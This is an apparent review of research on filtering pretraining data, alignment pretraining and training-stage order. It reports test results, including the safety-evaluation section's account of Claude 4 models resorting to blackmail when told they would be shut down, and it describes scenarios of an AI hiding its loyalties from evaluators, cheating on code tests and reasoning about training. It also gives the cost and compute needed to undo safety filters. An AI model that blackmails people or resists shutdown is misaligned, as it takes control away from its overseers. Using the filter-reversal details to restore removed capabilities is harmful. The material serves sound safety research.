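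Other developers also filter training data for harm, but often remove different material. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and personal data, and leaves filters for individual harms to future work.

### Attempts to put the knowledge back

*Deep Ignorance* tested whether fine-tuning could restore the lost knowledge, which Chen and colleagues did not. It also compared filtering with *circuit breaking*, one of the strongest safeguards that developers can add after training. Circuit breaking trains small additions to the network that scramble its internal activity on harmful text and leave its activity on harmless text unchanged. Before any tampering, circuit breaking was about as effective as filtering.

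Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, which has nothing to do with weapons, quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' proxy scores unchanged. The team then fine-tuned the models on specialist biology papers of the kind the filter was meant to remove, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as the models with safeguards added after pretraining.

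In an announcement from the University of Oxford (2025), Casper said that a model trained this way "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even if somebody tried to train it further. His claim is stronger than those in the paper, where the team concedes that 300 million tokens is not very much in absolute terms. Somebody who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run several thousand. The team puts more weight on the difficulty of collecting suitable text. Building the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and the team thinks good fine-tuning data could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need considerable expert help.

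Supplying the missing information in the prompt also gets around filtering, without any training. The team wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and put the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well because they could still read and reason about a passage they had never learned. Circuit breaking hindered models on this test, so it is useful to combine it with filtering, but no combination withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage at once.

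This weakness matters less if people can find the passage with a search engine, because the model then adds less. It could even be useful to a company that keeps its weights private, which could connect a filtered model to a restricted library for trusted users.

### False documents and bad habits

*Deep Ignorance* tested whether teaching a model false information protects it better than leaving it ignorant. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrote the specialist papers in two ways. One version changed names and numbers so that a layperson would not notice the errors, and the other replaced the specialist content with jumbled school biology. The researchers mixed these documents into the annealing phase of training.

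Training on false documents did not work. On tests that showed the answer options, the models learned the real material slightly more slowly during fine-tuning, but on the other evaluations the false documents were more likely to raise proxy scores than to lower them. The researchers suspect that text full of biological vocabulary made the models better at guessing. They also rewrote each paper separately, so the errors were inconsistent across papers and did not form a coherent false account.

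Filtering also seems to work badly against behavioural tendencies. Earlier studies found that removing toxic text from pretraining data sometimes made models easier to manipulate. *Deep Ignorance* examined 1.7-billion-parameter models from one of those studies and found that the filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning, but much more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of bad behaviour. The paper suggests that filtering suits precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request, which require no special knowledge. Filters also failed on Gemini's fine-tuning examples, described later, where the trait again had no obvious set of documents to remove.

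### Filtered protein models

In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published a study with a much less encouraging conclusion about fine-tuning. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) examines models of proteins instead of text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. The model trains by filling in hidden letters, which teaches it patterns that help researchers predict how a protein behaves.

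The team trained ESM-2 models, a widely used type, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The broadest filter removed all proteins from viruses and their close relatives, 4.8% of the collection. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, 0.11% of the collection. At 650 million parameters, the narrowest filter raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.102 and the broadest by 0.161, so removing 42 times as many entries had only 1.6 times the effect. Loss on other proteins hardly changed.

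Filtering had a greater effect on larger models because they make better use of viral data when they have it. One test measured how well the models' rankings of mutations by effect correlated with laboratory measurements. On viral proteins, going from the smallest to the largest model improved the correlation by 0.196 without filtering, but by only 0.071 with all viral proteins removed from the training data. On other proteins, the improvements were 0.232 and 0.231.

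Fine-tuning on the removed sequences reversed almost all of this. The most expensive case, restoring the 3-billion-parameter model's predictions of viral sequences, took 12 to 20 hours on one H100, a common AI chip, and cost $47 to $79. Doing the same for the 650-million-parameter model cost about $15. The restored models became slightly worse on non-viral proteins, but this loss was much smaller than their gain on viral ones.

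The team trained each model only once, and for fewer steps than the original ESM-2. The filter's effect was still growing when training stopped, so it might be larger in a fully trained model. The tests measure prediction, and nobody has yet established how prediction scores relate to the ability to cause harm.

### Why the two studies reach different verdicts

The two results are broadly consistent when compared in the same units. By the rule of 6 × parameters × tokens, the longest fine-tuning run in *Deep Ignorance* used about 13 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ operations), and restoring the largest protein model took 14 to 24. Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100, given suitable data. So the filtered protein model was not much easier to restore, if at all. The conclusions differ because *Deep Ignorance* found filtering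 durable compared with safeguards that fail almost at once, while Maiwald and colleagues found it cheap to undo relative to an attacker's budget.

Data availability matters a lot in practice, but it can't explain the experimental results, because both teams already had the data they needed. Most relevant protein sequences are public and ready for training, so computing makes up nearly the full cost of an attack. For weapons knowledge in text, finding and checking the material may cost far more than the training. That is a reason to control access to some datasets as well as to filter them.

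Protein patterns turned out to be rather specific, as facts are, so the kind of knowledge being filtered matters less than one might expect. A 650-million-parameter model trained without some viral families did worse mainly on those families, and it did not make up for the loss by generalising from the others. Still, data that the filter had allowed restored some of the lost ability. Fine-tuning on laboratory results for non-viral proteins closed 63% of the gap between the filtered model and the original unfiltered one, although an unfiltered model with the same extra training stayed ahead. In *Deep Ignorance*, 36 million tokens of permitted exam questions raised the proxy scores of both the filtered and unfiltered models by two points, so the gap remained. Scale AI describes a related problem in Evo 2, a DNA model trained on filtered data, whose hidden layers may retain harmful knowledge.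 In general, removing every document on a topic doesn't guarantee that a model will know nothing about it, because the model can still learn from related data.

Model size doesn't explain the different verdicts either. The *Deep Ignorance* models are only about twice as large as the largest protein model, which would add perhaps $100 if restoration costs kept rising at the rate seen between the two largest protein models. There is better evidence that size strengthens the initial effect of filtering. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found the same widening gap in language models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They suggest that a small model improves on any topic mainly by learning how language works in general, which it can do from other text. In their account, a larger model has already learned this and goes on to learn the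 topic itself, for which it needs the missing documents.

How well filtering appears to withstand fine-tuning can depend greatly on the measure used. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed the documents that were most strongly medical, which made up 20% of the tokens in their pretraining text. They measured recovery by how well a model predicted unseen medical articles. By this measure, a filtered model with a billion parameters matched an unfiltered one after fine-tuning on only 100,000 tokens.

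| Filtered model | What the test measured | Fine-tuning compute (exaFLOPs) |
|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance*, 6.9 billion parameters | Answers to biology questions | 13 (longest run) |
| Maiwald and colleagues, 3 billion | Predicting viral sequences | 14–24 to recover |
| Maiwald and colleagues, 3 billion | Ranking viral mutations | 4.8–7.1 to recover |
| Glarou and Jaggi, 1 billion | Predicting medical articles | about 0.0006 to recover |

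A model can probably get better at predicting medical articles by learning their vocabulary and style, long before it can answer difficult medical questions. That would explain much of the difference between the first and last rows, though the models also differ in size and subject. Protein sequences have no comparable writing style to learn first. Reports of how many tokens a filter resists should therefore specify which ability the attacker was trying to restore.

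### Removing words instead of documents

Filtering whole documents discards harmless text when only one paragraph is dangerous, and it can miss a dangerous sentence in an otherwise harmless page. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead filtered individual tokens, trying to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology.

To label individual tokens (words or parts of words), the researchers used an existing tool that splits a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, and picked out the roughly 600 that respond to medical content. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, and included neighbouring tokens with a weaker response. They then trained a small classifier to reproduce these labels with little compute. It examines the words on both sides of a token,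 because a word like "virus" can belong to medicine or to computing.

Rathi and Radford tried two ways of using the labels. With *loss masking*, the model processes a medical token as context but gets no training signal for predicting it. *Removal* also replaces the token with a placeholder, so the model never processes it.

Both token-level and document-level filtering became more effective as models grew. At 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model needed only about 1/30 of the training compute to predict medical text as well as the document-filtered model, and 1/7,000 to match the model trained with token removal. The token-filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. They did slightly worse in biology, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

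Filtering improved resistance to fine-tuning by much less. Models trained with token removal needed 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens to catch up with an unfiltered model as those treated with a leading unlearning method, while models trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many. These advantages are far smaller than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, and performance was again measured by how well the models predicted medical text.

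Filtering a subject out of the training data can make it easier to teach a model to refuse questions about it, depending on how the filtering is done. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with medical tokens removed refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the others. The document-filtered model did badly, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model only had to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That model had trouble telling one medical field from another, so a developer could not easily give it different rules for neurology and infectious disease.

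### Beyond leaving text out

Every filter depends on its labels, because a model will learn from the dangerous documents that a classifier misses. Roland and colleagues instead keep the dangerous text and try to confine what the model learns from it to small modules attached to the network, one for each sensitive subject. Text on a subject always trains that subject's module but only sometimes trains the shared weights. The developer can later switch modules off, so one training run can produce a restricted model for the public and a fuller one for approved laboratories.

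Their method was about as effective as filtering when all the data had correct labels, and better when half the labels were missing. With half missing, the filtered model knew as much about the restricted subjects as an ordinary model 85% of the way through training, compared with 60% for the modular model. Once a module has started to specialise, unlabelled text on its subject seems to train mostly that module. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports a similar advantage over filtering with mislabelled data. Nobody has yet shown how well the separation survives post-training.

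Glarou and Jaggi use the removed documents as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they take one step that makes the model worse at predicting medical text. In a model with a billion parameters, this raised the amount of fine-tuning needed to match an unfiltered model from 100,000 tokens to 2.09 million, with little loss of general ability. Applying an unlearning method to the filtered model after pretraining raised it to only 150,000 tokens.

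Suppression during pretraining gave more protection than leaving the text out, which complicates the contrast between never learning something and suppressing it later. It also succeeded where the false documents in *Deep Ignorance* had failed, perhaps because it pushed the model away from correct predictions without teaching it a consistent set of wrong ones. But 2.09 million tokens is still only 0.01% of the model's pretraining data, and Glarou and Jaggi have tested the method only on medicine and on models of up to a billion parameters.

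## Changing what the training text says about AI: the alignment pretraining experiment

*Deep Ignorance* suggested that filtering works better on precise facts than on behavioural tendencies. Its first author, Kyle O'Brien, then helped test whether pretraining text shapes one such tendency, namely how a model behaves when its prompt describes it as an AI. Science fiction and AI safety research often describe AI systems that deceive people or resist being switched off. A model trained on this text might learn that AIs behave this way, and then do so itself once a developer turns it into an assistant. Researchers call this *self-fulfilling misalignment*. A *misaligned* model is one that acts against what its developers and users intend.

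Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled experiment on whether training text about AI changes how a model behaves. They added text about badly behaved AIs to see whether the model would behave worse, and text about well-behaved AIs to see whether it would behave better.

### Four versions of the training text

The models have 6.9 billion parameters and about as much pretraining and mid-training as those in *Deep Ignorance*. The four main ones differ in what their training text says about AI:

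- The *unfiltered* model trained on the text as it stood.
- For the *filtered* model, the team removed documents that used AI terms, named fictional machines such as HAL 9000, or combined a word like "robot" with one like "kills". This took out 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the mid-training data, and repeats of other documents filled the gap.
- The third model trained on unfiltered text plus documents about misaligned AIs, which made up about 1% of the tokens.
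- The fourth had the same amount of extra text, but about aligned AIs.

Language models wrote the extra documents in the style of news articles, research papers, lectures and film plots. Each one describes an AI system making a high-stakes choice and explains why the AI rejected the alternative.

### How the models chose

The test has 4,174 questions, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from material on AI safety. Each describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, an AI must design its successor. It can give the successor the goals its developers specified, even though its own preferences may then disappear, or it can make the successor loyal to its own values and hide this from the evaluators. The misalignment score is the percentage of questions on which a model picks the bad option, averaged over four wordings and both orders of the answers. A model that guesses, or always picks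 the first answer, scores 50%.

Of these questions, 2,671 came from articles and podcasts. The extra documents cover the same scenarios, with about 2,800 aligned documents per question. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents. Adding aligned documents reduced misaligned choices from 45% to 9% on the article questions and from 40% to 6% on the textbook questions. Filtering out text about AI reduced them less, to 31% and 22%. Adding misaligned documents raised the rate to 51% on the article questions and left it at 40% on the textbook questions.

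Tice and colleagues also tried adding the documents late, either only during mid-training or during an extra billion tokens of training after it. Both versions used 500 million tokens of these documents, less than a tenth of the amount in the full version. All the models then went through the same post-training, which consisted of supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and preference training on about 270,000 pairs of responses.

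| Training text | Base model, misaligned choices (%) | After post-training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 35 |
| Filtered | 31 | 31 |
| Misaligned documents throughout | 51 | 27 |
| Misaligned documents in mid-training | 67 | 45 |
| Misaligned documents at the very end | 74 | 46 |
| Aligned documents throughout | 9 | 13 |
| Aligned documents in mid-training | 6 | 24 |
| Aligned documents at the very end | 1 | 15 |

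These scores are for the article questions. The post-trained models' only instructions were on how to answer. When the prompt also included an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model scored 34% and the model with aligned documents throughout scored 9%.

The unfiltered model's 45% is hard to interpret because it is close to the 50% expected from guessing. That model also favoured one answer position more strongly than the other models did, so some of its apparent misalignment may be indecision. Indecision can't explain the scores of 67% and 74%, so they are better evidence of self-fulfilling misalignment than the main comparison.

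Adding aligned documents late in training had the largest effect on base models, but not after post-training. At that point, adding them in mid-training gave about half the benefit of including them throughout, and adding them at the very end gave about nine-tenths. For a developer who already has a base model, adding them at the end takes much less compute than pretraining again. Nobody has explained why this worked better than adding them in mid-training, and with only one run per condition, the difference could be chance.

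After post-training, the model trained with misaligned documents throughout had a lower misalignment score than the model trained with no extra documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. Post-training slightly raised the score of the model trained with aligned documents throughout, from 9% to 13%. The researchers attribute this rise to the safety examples used in post-training, which mostly concern users asking for harmful help, whereas the test concerns an AI deceiving people or seeking power.

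The average score on seven tests of general ability fell from 49% to 45% when aligned documents were added throughout training, and to 47% with either late version. The score on one test of elementary science fell from 85% to 74%. Adding misaligned documents throughout lowered the average to 46%, so the drop probably has little to do with the documents' message. The team could not afford repeated runs to measure how much these scores vary by chance.

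### A prior over how an AI acts

Tice and colleagues explain the results with an *alignment prior*, the range of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model draws on when prompted to act as a particular character. If the prompt begins "You are an AI", the likely continuations depend on how AIs behaved in the model's training text.

One simple way to picture this is as a mixture of characters c:

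P(bad action | situation) = Σ P(c | "an AI", situation) · P(bad action | c, situation)

Suppose there are only two characters, a schemer who takes the bad action 90% of the time and a loyal assistant who takes it 5% of the time. If pretraining gives the schemer a weight of 0.4, the model takes the bad action 39% of the time. If post-training reduces that weight to 0.1, the rate falls to 13.5%, but post-training may shift the weights only in situations like the ones it covers. Documents about aligned AIs would lower the schemer's weight before post-training begins.

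Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in a fictional test where the model works as a company's email agent and learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Most of the models' safety training had been ordinary chat, without tools such as email. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) say they think that outside chat the models fell back on what stories had taught them to expect of an AI. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

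*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that earlier documents can steer later training. The researchers trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter base model on documents that explained the same cheese preferences differently, one set by a liking for affordable things and the other by a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same statements, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper items in areas such as art and fashion, and the second took more pro-American political positions. The fine-tuning data fitted either explanation, and the earlier documents determined which one the model generalised from.

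The prior may also come from text that isn't about AI. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model on stories in which a helpful character starts giving harmful advice after an insult. The fine-tuned model gave careful advice about a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping, then recommended bypassing it after the user was rude. Assistants can pick up traits from human characters in a similar role, so a filter for text about AI would miss some of what shapes them.

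### Objections, and a test at OpenAI

The aligned documents closely resemble the test because the team generated them from the article questions. Tice and colleagues point out that the improvement was almost as large on the textbook questions. But Claude wrote those too, in the same two-choice format and on similar risks, so they are not very different from the article questions. In another experiment, the team used public-domain novels, including *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to include a kind AI companion. These improved the misalignment score much less. Tice and colleagues accept that similarity to the test may be the main reason the aligned documents worked better. They also suggest that novels devote too many tokens to plot and scenery, or that a 6.9-billion-parameter model can't generalise that far.

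Choosing an answer is also different from acting. The team replies that its models are too weak for realistic tasks with tools, and that it preferred to use its computing budget to train several small models, at about $35,000 each, so that it could compare more kinds of data. It did test the questions on models it had deliberately misaligned by fine-tuning, and their scores rose as expected. This test also showed a limit of the method, because fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips made all four models broadly misaligned, including the one trained on aligned documents.

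Post-training was light compared with what large developers do, and it included no reinforcement learning. This is a serious concern because other differences in training can evidently produce much the same score as adding aligned documents. OLMo 3 7B, an open comparison model to which the team had added no documents, scored 15% on the same questions, close to the 13% of the model with aligned documents throughout.

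The December 2025 draft of *Alignment Pretraining* reported that later fine-tuning on harmless data (exam questions and Python code) returned some models to their old level of misalignment. The effect disappeared when the team repeated the test with much more data, and they concluded that they had "mostly" been "reading tea leaves". In the published version, the models stay near their post-training scores after this fine-tuning.

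In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* addressed size, realism and post-training together. The researchers took a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's earlier reasoning models, and trained one copy on 340 million tokens of the aligned documents and another on the same number of tokens of the misaligned ones. A third copy received neither. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

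On the original multiple-choice questions, the models ranked in the expected order, though with smaller gaps than before. On five of seven chat tests, the model trained on aligned documents scored about the same as the one trained on misaligned documents, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. One of the other two tests favoured the model trained on misaligned documents. On tasks where the models could cheat on code tests or secretly break rules, the three averages did not differ significantly. OpenAI speculates that documents of either kind make alignment failures more salient, which could help reinforcement learning to correct them. That would count against the idea that a model simply copies whatever its documents describe. The company also notes that 340 million tokens may be too few and that the effect might last longer if the documents were inserted earlier.

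### Later experiments and adoption

Anthropic's results were more encouraging. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out the character and values Anthropic wants, and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning that targeted harmless behaviour. OpenAI's reinforcement learning rewarded only correct solutions, which may explain some of the disagreement. Anthropic's documents also described the assistant's own character and the reasons for its choices, and Anthropic's models were far more capable than the models that learned little from *Huckleberry Finn*.

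Anthropic has used these methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. That model scored 0% on the blackmail tests, but Anthropic had also changed its fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the result cannot be attributed to the documents alone.

The documents seem to work best when combined with fine-tuning that matches them. Li, Wichers and colleagues tested 32-billion-parameter models on scenarios like the blackmail one. Fine-tuning on conversations with written-out reasoning reduced misaligned actions from 68% to 48% in one model and from 54% to 14% in another. Training on 41 million tokens of documents about the intended behaviour before this fine-tuning lowered the rates to 5% and 7%. But with enough fine-tuning data, the second model did equally well without the documents.

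Google DeepMind's interpretability team had a harder time with Gemini 3 Flash. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports weeks without positive results and, in early attempts, severe losses of general ability. The models could list the intended traits before they reliably showed them in conversation. Eventually, fine-tuning on the documents helped on most of the safety tests, while fine-tuning on example chats helped on all of them.

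Late insertion may be enough for some of a developer's goals but not others. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added short comments to about 10% of pretraining documents. The comments were written in the first person as the future assistant, judging the text by a written set of values. One model had the comments from the start of pretraining, and another had the same comments only at the end. Late insertion was enough to make a model resist *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around its refusals. But on moral dilemmas unlike anything in the training data, the model with early comments did better, by about 4 percentage points with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, and by 19 points with 3 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. The benefits shrank when post-training did not match the character in the comments. Tice and colleagues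 had tested their late documents on questions close to the documents' subject, where late insertion is more likely to look sufficient.

Although adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones, Tice and colleagues thought filtering might still be useful for text on how developers monitor models. In November 2026, Cameron Tice, writing as Cam (2026), developed this idea in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*. He suggests that laboratories remove details of specific training environments, evaluations and oversight methods from the pretraining data of potentially dangerous models. Some recent models reason about how their actions during training will affect their later behaviour, and he thinks such reasoning would be less useful to them if they knew less about training. The argument is conceptual, and experiments on it are still under way.

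## The order of stages: experiments on pretraining, mid-training and reinforcement learning

In the alignment pretraining experiment, the effect of the same kind of document depended on when the researchers added it. Order can matter even for a model with one parameter. Suppose the parameter starts at 0, and each training stage moves it halfway from its current value to that stage's target, which is +1 for one stage and −1 for the other. If the +1 stage comes first, the parameter moves to 0.5 and then to −0.25, which is halfway from 0.5 to −1. In the other order, it moves to −0.5 and then to +0.25. The two stages don't *commute*, meaning that their order changes the result. If each loss is half the squared distance to the target, the average of the two losses is lowest at 0, so training on both targets at once leaves the parameter where it started.

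If each stage covers a fraction a of the distance instead of half, the parameter ends at −a² or +a², depending on the order. The later stage always has more influence, but the difference shrinks quickly as the stages get shorter. If training alternates between the targets and moves the parameter only 1% of the way each time, it stays within 0.01 of zero. Mixing two kinds of data in one stage has much the same effect. Most of what a real model learns in one stage does not directly oppose what it learns in the next, so we need experiments to find out how much the order matters.

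### Synthetic problems with a known history

It is hard to tell what one training stage contributed to a real model, because nobody knows exactly what its pretraining text contained. If a model solves a new kind of problem after reinforcement learning (RL), its pretraining text may have already included problems of that kind from the web. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this uncertainty by generating the problems for every stage.

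Each problem starts as a graph showing which quantities depend on which, and the number of arithmetic operations sets the difficulty. A template turns the graph into a story, such as one about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school, so difficulty and subject can vary independently. A program checks the model's working against the graph, and an answer counts as correct only if every step is also correct.

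The team pretrained a model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. They then ran RL on 200,000 examples, in four versions that differed in difficulty. They report two scores. *Pass@1* is the share of problems that the model solves in a single attempt, and *pass@128* is the share that it solves at least once in 128 attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

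1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem will solve it at least once in 128 attempts (pass@128) about 92% of the time. If RL raises that 2% to 60%, pass@1 rises thirtyfold, but pass@128 rises only from about 92% to nearly 100%. Researchers call this *sharpening*, because the model has become more reliable at something it could already do. A large rise in pass@128 is better evidence of a new ability.

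On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL only sharpened the model, whatever the difficulty of the RL problems. On longer problems, pass@128 rose by up to 42%, as long as the RL problems had 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve occasionally. The gains disappeared when the RL problems were too easy or much too hard. This makes sense because this kind of RL compares several attempts at the same problem, six in this case, and gets no training signal if all of them succeed or all fail. With a 2% chance of success per attempt, about 11% of problems produce at least one success in six attempts, compared with fewer than one in a thousand when the chance is 0.01%.

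Another experiment tested whether RL could extend the model's skills to a less familiar subject. The pretraining data covered one kind of story thoroughly but included only two-operation problems about a second kind. RL then used problems of all lengths about both. When the second kind made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, RL could not extend the model's skills to it. At 1% it could, even for problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60%. Many of the longer correct solutions had a different structure from those for the familiar stories, so the model was not simply copying a pattern.

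To divide a fixed compute budget between mid-training and RL, the team expressed RL compute as an equivalent number of mid-training tokens. Six attempts at one problem, each 2,048 tokens long, took as much compute as roughly 20,000 tokens of mid-training. Both stages used problems with 11 to 14 operations, but mid-training supplied worked solutions. On problems of that length, spending 80% of the budget on mid-training and 20% on RL gave the highest pass@1. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, which neither stage had covered, spending 80% on RL worked better. Combining the two stages beat RL alone by 10.8% on these longer problems. The longer problems are the fairer test because mid-training had already shown the model how to solve the shorter ones.

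### Does reinforcement learning create new abilities?

Studies of larger models disagree about whether RL can take a model beyond its base model's abilities, and Zhang and colleagues describe both sides. Yang Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that it does not. In their tests, RL-trained models did better with a single attempt, but the advantage faded as the number of attempts grew. Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion using a synthetic task, in which RL enabled a model to apply combinations of functions that the base model could not handle. The ProRL project also reported large gains from long RL runs on tasks where the base models did badly.

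Zhang and colleagues think each side is right about the tasks it tested. Pretraining text covers ordinary mathematics and coding so well that RL mostly sharpens existing skills there, while the synthetic tasks left models more to learn.

Chess lets researchers follow RL's effect on single decisions. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games. They fine-tuned the models to write out possible continuations before moving, then ran RL on puzzles with one best move at each turn. On easy puzzles, RL mainly strengthened correct moves that the models already preferred. On hard puzzles, it could bring out correct moves that had been almost absent, but it also strengthened some wrong ones. These mixed effects may explain why pass@1 kept rising in the larger models while pass@16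 stayed nearly flat.

Whether a move that was "almost absent" counts as a new ability depends partly on the test. If a model chooses the right move once in 10,000 attempts, it has about a 1% chance of choosing it at least once in 128 attempts, so it will usually fail the test. RL can still strengthen the move if the model chooses it during training.

*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) looks at reasoning strategies instead of single moves. Its problems use arithmetic on eleven numbers that wrap around like hours on a clock, with shuffled labels so that the model can't rely on memorised sums. In some problems, the model gets a starting number and a list of operations and has to find the result, so the natural strategy is to work forward. In others, it gets the result and has to find the starting number, so it is easier to work backward, undoing each operation. The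 model can use either strategy on either kind of problem, but the unsuitable one requires some awkward algebra.

The researchers fine-tuned copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems with two to five steps. One copy trained on forward solutions, one on backward solutions and one on both, with the strategy chosen at random for each problem. Then they ran RL, rewarding only the final answer. These are the percentages of correct answers on problems with six to nine steps:

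| Strategies in fine-tuning data | Before RL | After RL on 2–5 steps | After RL on 6–9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 24.5 | 18.4 | 50.8 |
| Forward only | 57.0 | 48.0 | 58.3 |
| Both | 47.0 | 60.0 | 95.7 |

The model trained on both strategies learned within about 40 RL steps to match the strategy to the problem. The team calls this *strategy selection*. The slower process of getting better at a strategy, *strategy improvement*, required harder problems than those used in fine-tuning. Selection also explains why a habit such as backtracking can become much more common during RL. When 90% of the RL problems suited forward reasoning, about 90% of the model's solutions came to use it. (Rewards can spread habits unrelated to skill too.)

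Neither single-strategy model learned the missing strategy during RL. This is only weak evidence against new abilities, because RL had so little to build on. The forward-only model answered 10.7% of the backward problems correctly before RL and 11.0% after it, while random guessing would give about 9%, so most of the attempts that earned a reward may have been lucky guesses. The runs also lasted at most 1,000 steps, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge that new abilities seem to emerge in longer runs on difficult problems.

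A further test chained several problems together, with each answer feeding into the next problem. RL improved performance on chains of three to five problems if the fine-tuning data had included chains of two. RL did not help if the data had included only single problems, even though the model could solve each part of the chain. This conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' finding, and nobody has resolved the disagreement. But the experiments all indicate that RL needs some successful attempts to start from.

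### What mid-training adds

Mid-training is one way to provide those first successes. Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) tested it in *PRISM* on seven open base models with 3 to 24 billion parameters, running more than 500 experiments by IBM Research's count. Mid-training used about 27 billion tokens of mathematics, code, science, conversation and general web text. Mid-training followed by RL raised the average score on six reasoning benchmarks from under 12 to between 29 and 42. RL alone was much less effective for most of the base models and left their scores on the AIME, a school mathematics competition, near zero.

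The mid-training data strongly affected what the models learned in RL. When mid-training included science data, scores on GPQA-Diamond, a test of expert-level science, rose by 17 to 28 points during RL. Changing the mix of RL problems made a difference of less than 2 points.

Mid-training changed more than 90% of the weights, while RL changed about 5%, mostly in its first few hundred steps. RL made almost the same changes whether or not the model had been mid-trained, but they were far more useful in a mid-trained model.

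IBM Research reports the scores of three models on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems:

| Model | Base (%) | After mid-training (%) | After RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3-8B | 16.9 | 75.5 | 79.5 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 2.6 | 43.1 | 64.6 |
| Nemotron-H-8B | 66.6 | 61.6 | 83.0 |

Granite's average answer grew from 120 tokens to 2,254 after mid-training. The mid-training data included long worked solutions, which the models could imitate. With reinforcement learning alone, the models would have had to develop that style starting from their own short answers.

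*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026), an open recipe from NVIDIA, measures how much mid-training helps coding agents. The team trained Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a 30-billion-parameter model, on 500 billion mid-training tokens, then gave it the same supervised fine-tuning (SFT) as a copy without mid-training. The mid-trained model scored 64.5% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real faults in software projects, compared with 60.7% for the copy. It also scored higher on the benchmark's Multilingual version (62.8% compared with 55.8%) and Pro version (35.5% compared with 32.0%).

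About two-fifths of the training mixture was proposed code changes and the discussion around them. Whole software projects made up a fifth, and text repeated from pretraining made up another fifth. Only a tenth was *agentic traces*, records of AI agents working on tasks with tools, but these contributed most of the gain. In an earlier trial with 100 billion tokens, mid-training raised the SWE-bench Verified score by 0.8 points without traces and by 3.8 points with them. The traces included the tools' output, such as test logs and file contents. Training the model to predict this output in addition to the agent's own actions lowered the score by about 10 points.

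The results for a larger model were less consistent. Mid-training raised its score from 11.7% to 15.7% on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, but lowered its scores on SWE-bench Multilingual and Pro by one or two points. Singhal and colleagues ran each comparison only once and did not test whether the same number of tokens would have helped as much in longer pretraining or fine-tuning. The experiment therefore shows that the extra training helped, but not that it had to be a separate stage.

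### Forgetting and timing

Training on something new can damage what a model learned earlier, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. Liu and colleagues start from a standard inequality that limits the damage in one step of training. Let J_P be the loss on pretraining text, J_T the loss in the later stage and η the learning rate. The gradient ∇J is the direction in which a loss rises fastest, and L limits how sharply J_P can curve. Then

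change in J_P ≤ −η⟨∇J_P, ∇J_T⟩ + (Lη²/2)‖∇J_T‖²

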